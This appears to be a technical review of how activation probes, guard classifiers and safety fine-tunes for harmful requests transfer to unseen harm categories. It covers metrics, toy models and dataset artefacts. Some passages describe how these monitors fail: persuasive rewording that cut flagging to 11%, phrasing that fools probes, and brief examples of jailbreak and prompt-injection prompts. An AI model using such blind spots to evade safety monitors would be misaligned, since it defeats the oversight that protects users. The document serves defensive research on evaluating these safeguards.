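# Transfer of Weakly Supervised Harm Probes and Safety Fine-Tunes to Unseen Harm Categories

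## Harm categories, probes, fine-tunes and weak labels

Companies that offer large language models to the public try to keep people from using them to do harm. They train the model to decline certain requests, and many also run a second system that scores each conversation and flags suspicious ones. Both safeguards learn from labelled examples, usually sorted by topic, such as harassment or fraud. No collection covers every topic, so a safeguard trained on harassment and fraud will eventually face a request for help with a cyberattack. Researchers have tested several kinds of safeguard on topics missing from their training examples, and most report that part of the performance carries over. It is much less clear why only part does, and how much of this transfer comes from quirks of the tests.

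Careful human judgements of what counts as harmful are expensive, so developers often settle for labels from a smaller model or a crude rule.

### Harm taxonomies

A harm taxonomy lists the kinds of harmful request or content that a safeguard should catch, usually as broad categories divided into narrower ones. CatQA, from *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024), is a typical example. It sorts the uses that OpenAI's policies and Meta's Llama 2 policy prohibit into 11 categories with five subcategories each. Every subcategory has ten harmful questions, for a total of 550.

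| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Adult content | erotic text, pornography, explicit dialogue, nude imagery, adult humour |
| Child abuse | neglect, online predation, physical abuse, emotional abuse, sexual exploitation |
| Economic harm | investment scams, employment scams, financial fraud, market manipulation, theft of intellectual property |
| Fraud and deception | phishing, identity theft, counterfeiting, scamming, false advertising |
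| Hate, harassment and violence | cyberbullying, terrorism and extremism, racial hate, religious intolerance, gender-based violence |
| Illegal activity | cybercrime, drugs, weapons, theft and robbery, human trafficking |
| Malware | ransomware, spyware, trojans, adware, other malicious software |
| Physical harm | weapon making, self-harm, assault, unsafe practices, handling of hazardous material |
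| Political campaigning | lobbying, political misinformation, election advertising, activism, partisan commentary |
| Privacy violation | doxxing, surveillance, data theft, location tracking, deepfakes |
| Tailored financial advice | tax planning, debt management, retirement, real estate, personal investment |

Some categories in the table overlap. Weapons fall under illegal activity but weapon making falls under physical harm, and cybercrime and ransomware are also in different categories. If a researcher trains on illegal activity and tests on physical harm, the training set already covers weapons, so the test category is not entirely unseen. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a safety benchmark for Korean, criticizes another common list for the same problem, because its economic harm and fraud categories both deal with financial damage. Some CatQA categories are also harms in a looser sense than others.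 Tax planning is on the list because company policies restricted financial advice, and it is not obvious that a model should represent it as the same kind of thing as child abuse.

Harm taxonomies also go out of date. AIR-BENCH 2024 aimed for near-complete coverage, with 314 fine-grained risks drawn from government and company policies. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) ran an automated search over regulations from 2024 to 2026, found 31 policy clauses that fitted none of the 314, and added 21 new risks, including autonomous cyberattacks and the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Taxonomies can omit long-standing concerns too. *GSPR* (2025) gives the example of a school that wants a safeguard to enforce its academic integrity rules, which common safeguards may fail to interpret because their training taxonomy had no entry for them.

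### Activations, probes and mean differences

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, the activation. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update from one layer to the next as

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l},$$

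where $h_t^l$ is the activation for token $t$ after layer $l$. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP term (a small neural network inside the layer) transforms what is already there. Each layer adds to a running total, known as the residual stream. Because of the attention terms, the vector at the last token of a request can carry information about the whole request, which is why many studies take their measurements there.

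A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation $x$ as its input and returns a number between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The vector $w$ has one weight for each number in the activation, and $b$ shifts the cut-off. Training starts from arbitrary values of $w$ and $b$ and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the mismatch between the probe's outputs and the labels. The language model itself does not change. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained one such probe for each of the 55 CatQA subcategories, using only ten harmful prompts per subcategory and ten ordinary instructions for contrast. Each probe's $w$ then serves as a direction for that kind of harm. Using $w$ this way relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that models represent concepts as directions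 in activation space.

There is a cheaper way to get a direction, with no iterative training at all. Collect the activations of some harmful and some harmless prompts at a chosen layer, average each group, and subtract:

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The difference-in-means direction $v$ points from the mean activation of harmless prompts to the mean activation of harmful ones. Projecting a new prompt's activation onto $v$ gives its score, and a larger projection counts as more harmful. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) notes that $v$ coincides with Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical optimum for separating two groups, when both groups scatter equally in every direction around their means. Real activations scatter less evenly. A trained probe can tilt away from the noisy directions, though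 with few examples it can also fit chance patterns in the sample.

Both methods pick up any difference between the two groups, whether or not it relates to harm. Llorente-Saguer had to strip the final punctuation from his prompts, because the harmful ones ended with full stops and most of the harmless ones did not. Differences in topic are a subtler problem. If all the harmful prompts concern drugs and the harmless ones concern recipes and homework, $v$ points partly towards drugs as a subject. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, address this by pairing prompts that differ as little as possible except in intent. For example, one prompt asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and its partner asks the same about heirloom tomatoes.

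### Three systems whose transfer researchers study

A probe is trained on top of a model whose weights stay fixed. To transfer to an unseen harm category, it must rank harmful prompts from that category above harmless ones.

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further so that its own output is the verdict. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) give the model a conversation and a question, such as whether the user seeks help with a cyberattack, and train it to answer 1 or 0. The score is the probability of 1 divided by the combined probability of 1 and 0. Unlike training a probe, fine-tuning changes the model's internal weights, so the classifier can learn new features as well as use old ones. Guard models such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard are classifiers of this type. According to *GSPR*, these three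 each learned a single fixed taxonomy, with 14, 4 and 14 policies respectively.

"Unseen" is harder to define for classifiers than for probes, because a developer can describe a category in a classifier's prompt even when no training example came from it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a model that takes a written policy along with the content to classify. OpenAI recommends it for harms that are still emerging or for which developers have too few samples. A good score on a new category may then come from following the written definition rather than from having learned harm in general.

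A safety fine-tune changes the model's own answers. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful, collected its answers to harmful prompts, and had a second model criticise and rewrite the answers according to written principles. They then trained the first model on the rewritten answers. Every version got 1,000 examples, half of them plain helpfulness. In the broad versions, the other 500 covered many kinds of harm. In the narrow versions, all 500 came from one category, either harassment or illegal acts, after the researchers had removed prompts that also belonged to another specific category. Comparing the two shows how much training on one category improves behaviour in others. Fine-tunes are typically measured by the share of harmful requests that the model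 still answers, so their results are not on the same scale as those of probes. The two kinds of result also don't measure quite the same thing, since recognising harm and refusing are distinct inside a model. Zhao and colleagues found the signals for them at different tokens.

### Scoring a detector

The usual metric for a probe or classifier is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off, which makes it useful for comparing detectors, but it also averages over cut-offs that no one would use.

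Anyone deploying a detector has to choose a cut-off. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that it catches. The true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts caught when the cut-off allows one false alarm per hundred harmless prompts.

Suppose two detectors each score 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. Detector A ranks 90 of the harmful prompts above every harmless one and the other ten below every harmless one. Detector B ranks 100 harmless prompts highest (perhaps questions about how to kill a computer process), then all the harmful prompts, then the remaining 900 harmless ones. Both detectors put 90% of the harmful-harmless pairs in the right order, so both have an AUROC of 0.90. But if the cut-off allows ten false alarms, or 1% of the harmless prompts,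 Detector A catches 90 harmful prompts and Detector B catches none, because every prompt above its cut-off is harmless.

Real detectors fall between these extremes, but a high AUROC can still accompany a low true-positive rate at a strict cut-off. Llorente-Saguer measured a deployed safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. Even that false-positive rate is high for a large service, since a million harmless prompts a day would produce 10,000 false alarms. Martin and Roger therefore evaluate their strongest classifiers with a score that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, with extra weight on the low end. When a detector is applied to an unseen category, its AUROC can be fairly high even though its true-positive rate at a usable cut-off has fallen sharply, so it matters which measure a study reports.

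### Weak labels

A weak label comes from an imperfect source, such as a smaller model, a keyword rule or the model's own first guess. The standard experiment comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI project by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023). They studied the future problem of humans supervising systems more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Separately, they fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels to see the best it could do, a result they call the strong ceiling.

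Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a large model trained on a small model's labels outperforms the small model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a teacher with 70% and reaches 75%, and attributes the gain to the two models having learned different things. Burns and colleagues similarly argue that the large model has already learned a good representation of the task in its general training, so the labels only have to indicate which of the things it has learned is wanted.

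The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

A PGR of 1 means that the weak labels did as well as correct ones, 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative value means that it is worse. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) gives an example in which two small models had to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling was 0.863, so the student recovered 0.025 of a possible 0.138, a PGR of 0.181. Combining the votes of several supervisors raised the supervisor's score to 0.731 and the student's to 0.754, but the PGR fell to 0.174 because the supervisor gained more than the student. The PGR is therefore hard to interpret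 without the raw scores.

How much weak labels hurt depends on the pattern of their errors, and here a difference-in-means direction makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose that half the prompts are harmful and that the labeller flips a random fraction $e$ of the labels. The group labelled harmful then has the mean $(1-e)\mu_{\text{harmful}} + e\mu_{\text{harmless}}$, the other group has the reverse, and the difference is

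$$(1-2e)\,(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}).$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, the direction stays the same and only gets shorter (with a finite sample it also gets noisier). However, Burns and colleagues stress that weak models' mistakes depend on the example, which makes them much harder to correct than uniform noise. If a labeller marks every self-harm request harmless, those requests pull the harmless average towards themselves, and the direction tilts away from self-harm. This is worse than having no labels for the category, because the training data now include self-harm requests labelled as safe.

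### One harm direction or separate components

Training on some harms could help with others if the model has one shared harm direction. On this view, requests for malware and hate speech are harmful for the same reason and differ only in topic. A rival view is that the model has a separate component for each kind of harm, so labels must cover each kind.

A little algebra shows what is at stake. Write the harm direction of category $c$ as

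$$v_c = a_c\, g + r_c,$$

where $g$ is the shared direction (with length 1), $a_c$ is how much of it category $c$ contains, and $r_c$ is the category residual, at right angles to $g$. Park and colleagues split their directions this way, taking $g$ from prompt pairs pooled across all 11 CatQA categories. Now train on category A and test on category B. Along $v_A$, the gap between the average harmful and the average harmless prompt of category B is proportional to

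$$v_A \cdot v_B = a_A a_B + r_A \cdot r_B.$$

In the first picture, the shared term $a_A a_B$ is large for every pair of categories, so examples from any one category should help considerably with the others. In the second, the shared term is near zero, leaving only the residual term. The residual term matters for similar categories, such as fraud and economic harm, but hardly at all for fraud and self-harm.

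A mixture is also possible, and perhaps the more natural guess, with a moderate shared part plus residuals that carry some harm information of their own. Partial transfer is consistent with nearly all of these hypotheses. Even if there is a single shared direction, a direction estimated from one category will usually include some of that category's topic in $r_A$, which adds scatter to the scores on other categories and lowers the AUROC. Separate components that overlap a little would also give partial transfer, as would a test set that shares its style or source with the training data. The hypotheses differ more sharply on the effect of extra labels. If there is one direction, more examples of a familiar category help to estimate it, which also improves detection of an unfamiliar category. If there are many, the probe will not work on the unfamiliar category until someone labels examples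 of it or of something close to it.

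## What success on an unseen category can and cannot prove

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how a probe trained on fraud could reach an AUROC of 0.85 on self-harm requests for quite different reasons.

### A shared direction plus residuals

The model simplifies the earlier decomposition by giving every category the same ingredients in the same amounts. The harmful-minus-harmless difference of category $c$ is

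$$v_c = a\,g + b\,r_c,$$

where $g$ is the shared harm direction and $r_c$ is the direction of the category residual. All these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so $a$ and $b$ are the sizes of the shared and category-specific parts. Each group of prompts scatters around its mean equally in every direction (isotropic noise), following a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$.

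A probe with weights $w$ gives each prompt the score $w \cdot x$. Within a category, the scores of harmless prompts have a standard deviation of $s|w|$. The scores of harmful prompts have the same spread, around a mean that is higher by $w \cdot v$. Now draw one prompt of each kind at random and subtract the harmless score from the harmful one. The result has mean $w \cdot v$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s|w|$, because the variances of the two scores add. AUROC is the probability that this result is positive:

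$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot v}{\sqrt{2}\,s\,|w|}\right).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and the number in the brackets is the z-score. A z-score of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.50, 1 gives 0.84, and 2 gives 0.98.

If the probe is the difference-in-means direction of the test category B itself, then $w = v_B$ and the z-score is $|v_B| / (\sqrt{2}\,s)$. If the probe comes from category A instead, the z-score is

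$$\frac{v_A \cdot v_B}{\sqrt{2}\,s\,|v_A|} = \frac{|v_B|}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\,\cos\theta_{AB},$$

where $\theta_{AB}$ is the angle between the two directions. So the z-score on an unseen category is the z-score of that category's own probe times a cosine. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives the same rule for a different kind of transfer, in which a probe stays the same while the language model under it changes.

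In the model, the cosine between any two categories is $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 1/2 if the shared and specific parts are equally large. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 on its own category has a z-score of 2.05. On an unseen category, the cosine of 1/2 halves the z-score to 1.03, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

Training on several categories helps because their residuals partly cancel. The average of $k$ category directions is $w = a\,g + \frac{b}{k}(r_1 + \dots + r_k)$. The shared part keeps its full size, while the length of the combined residual falls to $b/\sqrt{k}$. The cosine with an unseen category is then

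$$\frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2/k}\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}.$$

With $a = b$, the formulas give these scores on the test category:

| Training categories | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The test category itself | 0.98 | 72% |
| One other category | 0.85 | 19% |
| Two others | 0.88 | 26% |
| Four others | 0.90 | 31% |
| Ten others | 0.92 | 36% |
| Unlimited others | 0.93 | 39% |

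Most of the improvement comes early, and it stops at 0.93. With unlimited other categories the probe becomes $g$, and no number of fraud or malware examples will add the self-harm residual. At a strict cut-off, that probe catches little more than half as many harmful prompts as a probe trained on the unseen category. A probe trained on four categories also scores lower on each of them than a probe trained on that category alone, 0.95 against 0.98. All of this assumes correct labels and enough examples to estimate the means exactly.

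Real activations follow the cosine rule only roughly. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models (models without chat training) and applied them to versions further trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. In the new versions, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 30 to 35 degrees. By the cosine rule, the old probe should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation that a freshly trained probe achieves, but it kept 88% to 98%. In chat-trained versions of the same base models, the old probe kept more separation than the rule predicts in some cases and less in others.

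The weakest assumption is probably that noise is equal in all directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which concerns probes for truthful statements, the activations had 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimensionality below 100. An ordinary cosine counts thousands of directions along which the activations barely vary. The Mahalanobis cosine weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

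$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. If the variance is equal in all directions, this reduces to the ordinary cosine. Across pairs of training and test domains, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, against 56% for the ordinary one. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) has the same near-linear relation across eight conditions that varied the model, layer and concept. The logic of the illustration therefore seems to hold up, but a plain angle between two harm directions can be a poor guide to transfer.

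### Related categories without a shared direction

The next example has no $g$. Its six categories fall into two families, one containing fraud, phishing and counterfeiting and the other harassment, hate speech and violent threats. Any two directions have a cosine of 0.86 if they belong to the same family and zero if they don't, so the model has nothing that corresponds to harm in general.

A researcher holds out one category from each family and trains on the remaining four. If each category direction has length 1, the sum of the four has a squared length of $4 + 4(0.86)$, and its dot product with a held-out direction is $2(0.86)$. The cosine is

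$$\frac{2(0.86)}{\sqrt{4 + 4(0.86)}} \approx 0.63,$$

and the AUROC is 0.90. The shared-direction model also gave 0.90 after training on four categories. From this experiment the researcher has no way to tell which model is right.

The transfer matrix distinguishes between three models, and the columns below give the AUROC under each. In the last model, the shared direction accounts for only 23% of each category direction's squared length.

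| Probe trained on | Shared direction, $a=b$ | Two unrelated families | Weak shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test category | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| One category of the same family | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| One category of the other family | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Four categories, two per family | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

If all the categories share one direction, every off-diagonal cell of the matrix has the same value, whereas two unrelated families produce two blocks of 0.96 with chance elsewhere. The average can be the same in both cases. With two families, each row has two off-diagonal cells at 0.96 and three at 0.50, which average 0.68, and a weak shared direction gives 0.68 in every off-diagonal cell.

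An off-diagonal average of 0.85 would rule out two equal, isolated families, because even perfect transfer within each family would bring the average only to 0.69. A high average over single-category probes is therefore decent evidence against isolated families. A high score from a probe trained on many categories at once is much weaker evidence, because the probe can add the two families' directions together, and the sum points at least partly towards all six categories. A linear direction that works on every tested category may therefore be a sum produced by training rather than a direction the categories share. If the researcher then tests cyberattacks, the four-category probe would fall to 0.50 if they belong to neither family, but stay at 0.90 under the shared-direction model.

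Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how much a probe depends on having a closely related dataset in its training data. He trained probes on a collection that included AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests. When he left out one of the two, the probe caught 71% of the harmful requests on average. When he left out both, it caught 45%. Leaving out whole groups of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) made almost no difference. The probe caught 71% of them with the related dataset in training and 70% without it. His groups are kinds of attack rather than topics of harm, so the results are not direct evidence about fraud or self-harm, but they show that transfer can depend on related training data for one group and not for another.

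Researchers have found both patterns outside harm detection. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), the directions for detecting false model outputs were largely the same within a dataset and nearly orthogonal across datasets. The cosines between datasets were at most 0.154, against about 0.013 for random directions. Transfer was better between datasets with higher cosines, with a correlation of 0.86 over six pairs. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports a mixture of the two patterns, in which probe directions align closely within a benchmark and moderately across benchmarks. Closer alignment within datasets than across them is ambiguous, because datasets differ in who wrote them and how, as well as in what the probe is supposed to detect.

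### Artefacts that look like transfer

Differences in source matter because they can imitate a shared harm direction exactly. Suppose that a researcher compares every harm category with the same set of ordinary requests. Everything that distinguishes the harmful collections from that set then enters every category's difference:

$$v_c = a\,g + b\,r_c + h\,u.$$

Here $u$ is the direction of the accidental differences, such as length, phrasing or the sensitivity of the subject, and $h$ is their size. If $a = 0$, so that there is no shared harm signal, and $h = b$, the arithmetic is the same as before with $u$ in place of $g$. The probe scores 0.85 on an unseen category after training on one category and 0.90 after training on four, and the matrix is uniform. A uniform matrix is good evidence of a common direction, but it does not show that this direction represents harm.

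Tsatsos's results give an idea of how much the choice of harmless prompts can affect a probe's AUROC. He trained probes on XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that puts alarming words into both safe and unsafe requests, and tested them on 655 toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. The AUROC was between 0.944 and 0.998 when the probes had to separate these toxic prompts from ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset. It fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 when the same probes had to separate the same toxic prompts from harmless prompts that merely sound harmful.

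Probes can also learn from phrasing. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell harmful prompts from everyday ones, and the probes were over 98% accurate on prompts from the same sources. The researchers then used a language model to replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the same harmless content was paraphrased into a different form, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of it as harmless. They had evidently learned a good deal about how people write requests in harmful datasets.

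Vocabulary alone was also enough to achieve much of the original performance. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, reached accuracies between 0.84 and 1.00 on the same data, mostly above 0.95. This doesn't show that probes always rely on word counts alone. On XSTest, where both classes contain alarming words, Tsatsos's probes scored 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier scored 0.728. On the OR-Bench prompts, the gap was smaller, as little as 0.03 for one model.

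More broadly, a probe can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin assembled 18 datasets, six of which contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. In those eleven, anything that identifies the source also reveals the label. A classifier identified the source from a model's internal features 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. On one 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Holding out a harm category does not prevent this problem if the held-out category and the training categories come from the same dataset, since the probe has already been trained on prompts from that source.

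Source differences can also make transfer look worse than it is. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench in turn, the probe caught 91% of the AdvBench prompts but only 43% of the HarmBench prompts. Both are collections of harmful requests, so most of that gap probably comes from how people built the datasets. A researcher who trained on fraud from one source and tested on self-harm from another might see a similar drop and wrongly conclude that the model represents the two harms separately.

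Even closely matched prompts can leave harm confounded with refusal. Park and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. This ensures that the model distinguishes the two prompts, but it also means that harm and refusal vary together throughout the data. A direction derived from these pairs might therefore transfer partly because it tracks refusal, although the researchers took their measurements at the end of the user's request, where Zhao and colleagues had found the harm signal.

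### Why rankings transfer when thresholds do not

Harmless prompts have different average activations in different categories because their topics differ, as with a question about medication and one about tax. The model has so far left out this difference. To include it, let the topic shift all the prompts in a category, both harmful and harmless, by a vector $t_c$. Every score in the category then changes by $w \cdot t_c$. The order of the scores within the category stays the same, and so does the AUROC, but the cut-off is now in the wrong place.

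Suppose the probe with an AUROC of 0.85 on an unseen category uses the cut-off that flags 1% of harmless prompts in the training category. If the new topic doesn't shift the scores, the probe flags 1% of the new category's harmless prompts and catches 19% of the harmful ones. If the new topic raises every score by one standard deviation, the probe catches 55% of the harmful prompts but flags 9% of the harmless ones. If the topic lowers every score by the same amount, the probe catches 3% of the harmful prompts and flags almost none of the harmless ones. The AUROC within the category is 0.85 in all three cases.

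The AUROC does change if the researcher compares the new category's harmful prompts with harmless prompts from the training category. In the example, it becomes 0.96 when the topic raises the scores and 0.63 when the topic lowers them. Pooling scores across categories mixes these comparisons. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeatedly left out one of 29 datasets and retrained several kinds of probe. A small neural network probe had a mean AUROC of 0.844 within the held-out datasets that contained both classes, but an AUROC of 0.747 on scores pooled across them. A linear probe reached 0.845 on the pooled scores, so how much pooling lowers the AUROC depends on the kind of probe.

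The clearest example of a monitor's ranking staying stable while its verdicts change comes from rewording requests. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), changing the wording lowered the AUROC of each of a monitor's components by at most 0.03. But when requests the monitor had flagged in plain form were reframed in persuasive language, it flagged only 11% of them. Fomin found that the best cut-off on a probe's 0-to-1 scale ranged from 0.01 for some held-out datasets to 0.73 for another.

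When the dataset changes, the ranking and the cut-off usually both get worse. Tsatsos set a cut-off that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it caught between 19% and 34% of the OR-Bench toxic prompts. The AUROC also fell, as described above, so calibration explains only part of the loss.

Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful collection, then measured accuracy on unseen collections. Some probes got fewer than 1% of HarmBench prompts right. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so this accuracy is the share that the probe flagged at a fixed cut-off. A low share might mean only that all the scores had dropped, with harmful prompts still scoring above harmless ones. That cannot explain the result for one probe, on a 70-billion-parameter model, which flagged 0.5% of HarmBench and 5.4% of Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions. A uniform drop in scores would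 not make a good detector flag harmless prompts ten times as often as harmful ones. Another probe, on an 8-billion-parameter model with different training data, flagged 29% of HarmBench and 14% of Dolly. This is better than chance, and the low share flagged on HarmBench may be partly a problem with the cut-off.

### Checks for a held-out category test

A good test gives each harm category its own harmless prompts, matched in subject and phrasing. In the model, close matching removes $u$ and the topic shift from the comparison. XSTest has this structure, pairing "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos held out each kind of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterpart, so that no probe was trained on one half of a contrast and then tested on the other. A classifier that sees only the text is a quick check on the matching. If it transfers about as well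 as the probe does, the result is little evidence about the model's internal representation of harm.

Examples that belong to two categories, like the weapons questions in CatQA, must be removed. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for malware that steals personal data, which is both malware and a privacy violation. For each pair of categories, Orgad and colleagues had a language model assign every training prompt to all the categories that fitted. They kept only prompts that belonged to the training category and not to the test category, then checked the remaining prompts by hand. They also removed test prompts that belonged to the training category. This filtering uses up data quickly. They skipped any pair with fewer than 50 training prompts left, a minimum that suited their method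 of deleting model weights. CatQA has 50 questions per category before filtering.

Researchers should also report the full transfer matrix, with one row for each training category and a separate AUROC for each test category, because blocks are visible only in the individual cells. A row for a task unrelated to harm is also useful. Martin and Roger included one in their study of classifiers, using 25,000 film reviews labelled by sentiment. If training on film reviews helped with cyberattacks as much as training on chemical harm did, the improvement could hardly come from a shared representation of harm.

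Finally, each column needs a ceiling, meaning the score of a probe trained on the target category itself with a similar number of examples. An AUROC of 0.85 is hard to interpret without it. If the ceiling is 0.98, the transferred probe has half the z-score of the target's own probe. If the ceiling is 0.87, it has 92% of that z-score, and the category is hard for any linear probe on those activations. This ratio also estimates the cosine in the model, so it makes easy and difficult categories easier to compare than raw AUROC does. The ceiling probe should train and test on prompts from different sources. Otherwise it can use the quirks of its own dataset, as Fomin's probes did when they scored 0.996, and the transferred probe will look worse than it is.

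## Activation probes tested on unseen harm categories

Public collections of harmful prompts are grouped by dataset rather than by topic, so researchers who test probes on unfamiliar harm usually hold out a dataset. Fomin also held out whole classes of prompts, and performance on direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. What this drop means for unseen harm categories depends on what the class contained.

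### Holding out direct harmful requests

Fomin's main probe was a logistic regression on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. It used the last layer's activation at the last token of the user's message. His benchmark had 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and he grouped the datasets by how the attack works. AdvBench and HarmBench formed the class of direct harmful requests. Jailbreaks formed another class, as did indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails, code or tool outputs that an AI agent reads. Five datasets of ordinary prompts formed a harmless class.

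Holding out a whole class from training, rather than one dataset, greatly reduced accuracy only on direct requests. Accuracy on indirect injections was 62.3% with one dataset held out and 61.6% with the whole class held out. On harmless prompts it fell from 94.2% to 90.5%. Fomin attributes the larger drop on direct requests to the clustering of AdvBench and HarmBench in activation space, where average similarity is 0.625 within the class and 0.550 outside it. When one of the two is in the training data, the other is therefore fairly similar to the training data.

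The same harm topic can appear in more than one of these classes. One of Fomin's example prompts, from AdvBench, asks for ways to obtain firearms illegally. Another, from the jailbreak dataset WildJailbreak, uses a role-play between two bots to ask how to produce botulinum toxin. Removing AdvBench and HarmBench therefore removes short, blunt requests from the training data but leaves other requests about weapons. The 26-point loss is a rough indication of the effect of changing the form of a request. Results on an unseen harm topic could be better because the form would be familiar, or worse because the subject would be new.

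The 44.6% is the share caught at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, so it also doesn't show that the probe failed completely. At that cut-off, the probe flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts when Fomin held out one dataset at a time. The probe's ranking of prompts may have held up better than its performance at the cut-off, but the only AUROC he gives for the experiment, which fell by 2.8 points, pools all the classes.

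The token position at which a probe reads activations can matter nearly as much as its training data. With AdvBench in training, Fomin's probe caught 43% of HarmBench when it read the last token of the user's message, and 65% when it read the final token of the chat template, the fixed text that the software adds after the message. Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal in the template text, so the extra 22 points may come from refusal rather than from recognition of harm. Reading the later token lowered the share of injected emails caught from 71% to 29%.

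The results also depend on the model. When InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, was held out of training, the probe caught 98.9% of the injections on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, AUROCs were above 0.99 in cross-validation but fell to between 0.83 and 0.92 when one dataset at a time was held out.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies for this gap, such as reweighting the datasets and training the classifier so that it could not identify a prompt's source. The best of them raised accuracy by 0.7 points. In another, he deleted from the activations the 16 directions that best identify the source. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The source direction $u$ was at right angles to the harm direction in the toy model of the previous section, but these results suggest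 that the two overlap in a real model, so subtracting the artefact also removes some of the harm signal.

### High scores from 100 labelled examples

Llorente-Saguer got much better results with far fewer labels. He used 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, made up of a base, a chat-trained and an "abliterated" version from each of four families. The abliterated versions had their refusal direction removed. For each model, he fitted a direction on 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions, using another 50 of each to choose the layer. He started from the difference in means and adjusted it to maximise a smooth approximation of the AUROC.

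The mean AUROC on the test set was 0.982, and the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate was 0.797. The abliterated models scored within 0.003 AUROC of their chat-trained counterparts, so at least this detector did not depend on the refusal direction.

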